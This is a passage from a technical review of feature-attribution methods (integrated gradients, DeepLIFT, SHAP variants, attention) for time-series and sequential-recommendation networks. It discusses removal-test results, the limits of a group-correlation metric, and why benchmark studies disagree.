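Counts of wins don't show how large the wins were, and nine pairs is a small sample. A fair coin comes up heads at least six times in nine throws about a quarter of the time, so DeepLIFT's record is compatible with chance. The four wins of gradient-weighted attention over integrated gradients are no stronger evidence. Nine wins out of nine are much harder to explain by chance, even though the pairs share data and are not independent.

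DeepLIFT's three losses all involved attention. Fan and colleagues suspect self-repair, but PyHealth's fallback to ordinary gradients inside attention could also explain them. The results therefore don't show whether the weakness lies in DeepLIFT or in this implementation.

### Histories of 1,000 steps

The longest inputs in any of these removal tests come from recommendation models. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) applies attribution methods to networks that predict whether a user of a short-video app will watch the current video for at least 18 seconds, given the user's last 100 or 1,000 videos. On a second dataset, MovieLens, the networks predict the next film from a history of 200.

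To avoid off-distribution inputs, the study trains each network twice. Model A trains normally and supplies the attributions. Model B has the same architecture but trains with a random 5% of each history set to zero, and it serves only to measure the effect of masking. The test works as follows:

1. Rank the steps of a history by model A's attribution and cut the ranking into 20 groups of 5% each.
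2. Mask one group at a time and record model B's probability, averaged over all test histories.
3. Calculate the correlation between the 20 average attributions and the 20 average probabilities.

Masking important groups should lower the probability, so −1 is the best result:

| Network | Method | 100 videos | 1,000 videos | 200 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Random ranking | −0.071 | 0.064 | −0.012 |
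| Convolutional | Integrated gradients | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| Convolutional | GradientSHAP | −0.986 | −0.940 | −0.792 |
| Convolutional | DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP (same scores) | −0.976 | −0.934 | −0.799 |
| Convolutional | KernelSHAP | −0.978 | −0.823 | −0.867 |
| Convolutional | LIME | −0.582 | −0.224 | −0.897 |
| Convolutional | Grad-CAM | 0.067 | 0.458 | 0.021 |
| Plain transformer | Raw attention | 0.930 | 0.178 | −0.951 |
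| Plain transformer | Gradient-weighted attention | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
| SASRec (transformer) | Raw attention | 0.375 | 0.142 | −0.032 |
| SASRec (transformer) | Gradient-weighted attention | −0.948 | −0.983 | −0.904 |
| BERT4Rec (transformer) | Raw attention | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
| BERT4Rec (transformer) | Gradient-weighted attention | −0.881 | −0.923 | −0.961 |
| TimeSliver | Its own attributions | −0.961 | −0.888 | −0.841 |

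Integrated gradients performed almost as well with the tenfold longer history, but gradient-weighted attention weakened sharply in the plain transformer, from −0.825 to −0.308. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which spreads attention more evenly as sequences grow.

That explanation is incomplete. SASRec and BERT4Rec also use softmax attention, and their scores at 1,000 videos were −0.983 and −0.923. The plain transformer also declined unevenly, scoring −0.946 at 300 videos, −0.368 at 500, −0.666 at 750 and −0.308 at 1,000. Something specific to that network or its training may be responsible. The comparison with SASRec and BERT4Rec is a little uncertain because, according to the paper's appendix, these two were trained only on MovieLens, but the paper's results include their scores for the video data.

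The result for integrated gradients is also limited, because Pandey and colleagues applied the method only to the convolutional network. Although its input is long, that network has little of the structure that makes long-range dependencies hard to explain. It has three layers with filters of width 3, which together cover 7 steps if the filters skip none, and it then averages over all positions. Every video therefore has an equally short route to the output, so the gradient does not pass through a long chain of updates where it could fade. Two videos far apart can influence each other's effect only after the averaging.

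The networks may not have benefited from the older videos. All five architectures predicted slightly worse with 1,000 videos than with 100. For the convolutional network, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.758 to 0.720.

### What the group correlation can hide

A correlation ignores the size of an effect. If masking the top group lowered the probability from 0.700 to 0.699 and masking the other groups lowered it by proportionally less, the correlation would still be −1. With 1,000 videos and an averaging network, one would expect small effects, but the published scores do not show them.

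The top group can also dominate the correlation. Suppose its average attribution is ten times that of each of the other 19 groups, and masking it lowers the probability by 0.10. Suppose also that the effects of masking the other groups are random noise around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The correlation is then about −0.91, the same as for integrated gradients at 1,000 videos, even though the ranking of the other 95% of the history is worthless.

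Averaging over all test histories before calculating the correlation hides mistakes on single histories. A method could miss the decisive video for one user in five and still produce a strong correlation. The test also restores each group before masking the next, so it does not detect redundancy between groups. If either of two videos would be enough for the prediction and they fall into different groups, masking either group alone changes nothing.

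Using a second network raises a milder form of an objection that Turbé and colleagues made to retraining. Model B might not use the same videos as model A, so the test measures whether one network's attributions predict another's behaviour. The high correlations suggest that the two usually agree on average.

Pandey and colleagues examined where in the history the attributions fall. On the video data, integrated gradients gave about the same average score to old and recent videos. On MovieLens, its scores peaked sharply at the most recent films, which is plausible for predicting the next film. A removal test run separately on the oldest and newest parts of each history would show whether the scores of old videos are as trustworthy as those of recent ones.

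### Where the disagreements come from

Part of the conflict arises because "SHAP" refers to two different methods. Serramazza and colleagues got their strong SHAP results with Shapley value sampling, while the method that lost to integrated gradients on MIMIC-IV was KernelSHAP. Serramazza and colleagues also tested KernelSHAP, which was close to random on single cells of the synthetic task. Jang and colleagues did not test Shapley value sampling. In the studies here, Shapley value sampling was clearly worse than integrated gradients only for ResNet on single synthetic cells.

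KernelSHAP's results ranged from useless to excellent, and were worse when there were more players. It did badly with the 3,000 or 4,000 cells of the synthetic recordings and well with 100 videos, where each video was one player. Grouping cells into chunks also improved its results. GradientSHAP may have a similar problem. It ranked near the bottom on Serramazza and colleagues' synthetic task but near the top in Turbé and colleagues' study. In Serramazza and colleagues' study, it took about a tenth as long as integrated gradients, which is consistent with using very few random draws.

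Architecture matters a great deal for DeepLIFT and much less for integrated gradients. The results of Turbé and colleagues allow a direct comparison because the test and the data stay the same across networks. The table shows how far each method's area exceeded that of the random ranking, as a percentage of the lead that Shapley value sampling had:

| Network | DeepLIFT: synthetic, FordA, heartbeats | Integrated gradients: synthetic, FordA, heartbeats |
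|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 31%, 34%, 30% | 71%, 92%, 92% |
| Convolutional | 71%, 94%, 79% | 78%, 95%, 90% |
| Transformer | 46%, 15%, 62% | 97%, 47%, 92% |

Turbé and colleagues used Captum, which cannot reach the gates inside built-in LSTM layers, and DeepLIFT's weak results on the LSTM are consistent with that limitation. Integrated gradients has no consistent weakness on the LSTM. But this LSTM is bidirectional, so it also reads the series backwards, which gives early readings a short route to the output. This makes it a mild test of fading gradients.

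In a harder case, Jang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to recognise physical activities from 600 time steps. Integrated gradients reached a CPD of 0.573, compared with 0.380 for Extrmask. But walking looks much the same at the start and the end of a recording, so the network could have relied on only the last few steps. If it did, a method that detected the influence of only those steps would have scored well.

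The metric explains most of the conflict between Jang and colleagues' results and those in the papers that introduced the newer methods, since changing it reversed the ranking on the same network and patients. The baseline explains less. Replacing cells with zeros might favor integrated gradients with a zero baseline, but when Jang and colleagues used averages instead, the method's CPD on MIMIC-III was 0.243, still well above Extrmask's 0.154. GradientSHAP then moved slightly ahead, with 0.250.

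The task can affect the result as much as any other factor. In the plain transformer, raw attention had a correlation of 0.930 on histories of 100 videos, which means that masking the most attended videos lowered the probability least. On MovieLens, the same method and architecture had a correlation of −0.951. The video networks make a prediction about the whole history, whereas the next film on MovieLens depends heavily on the latest ones, so attention that favours recent steps will look faithful only on MovieLens.
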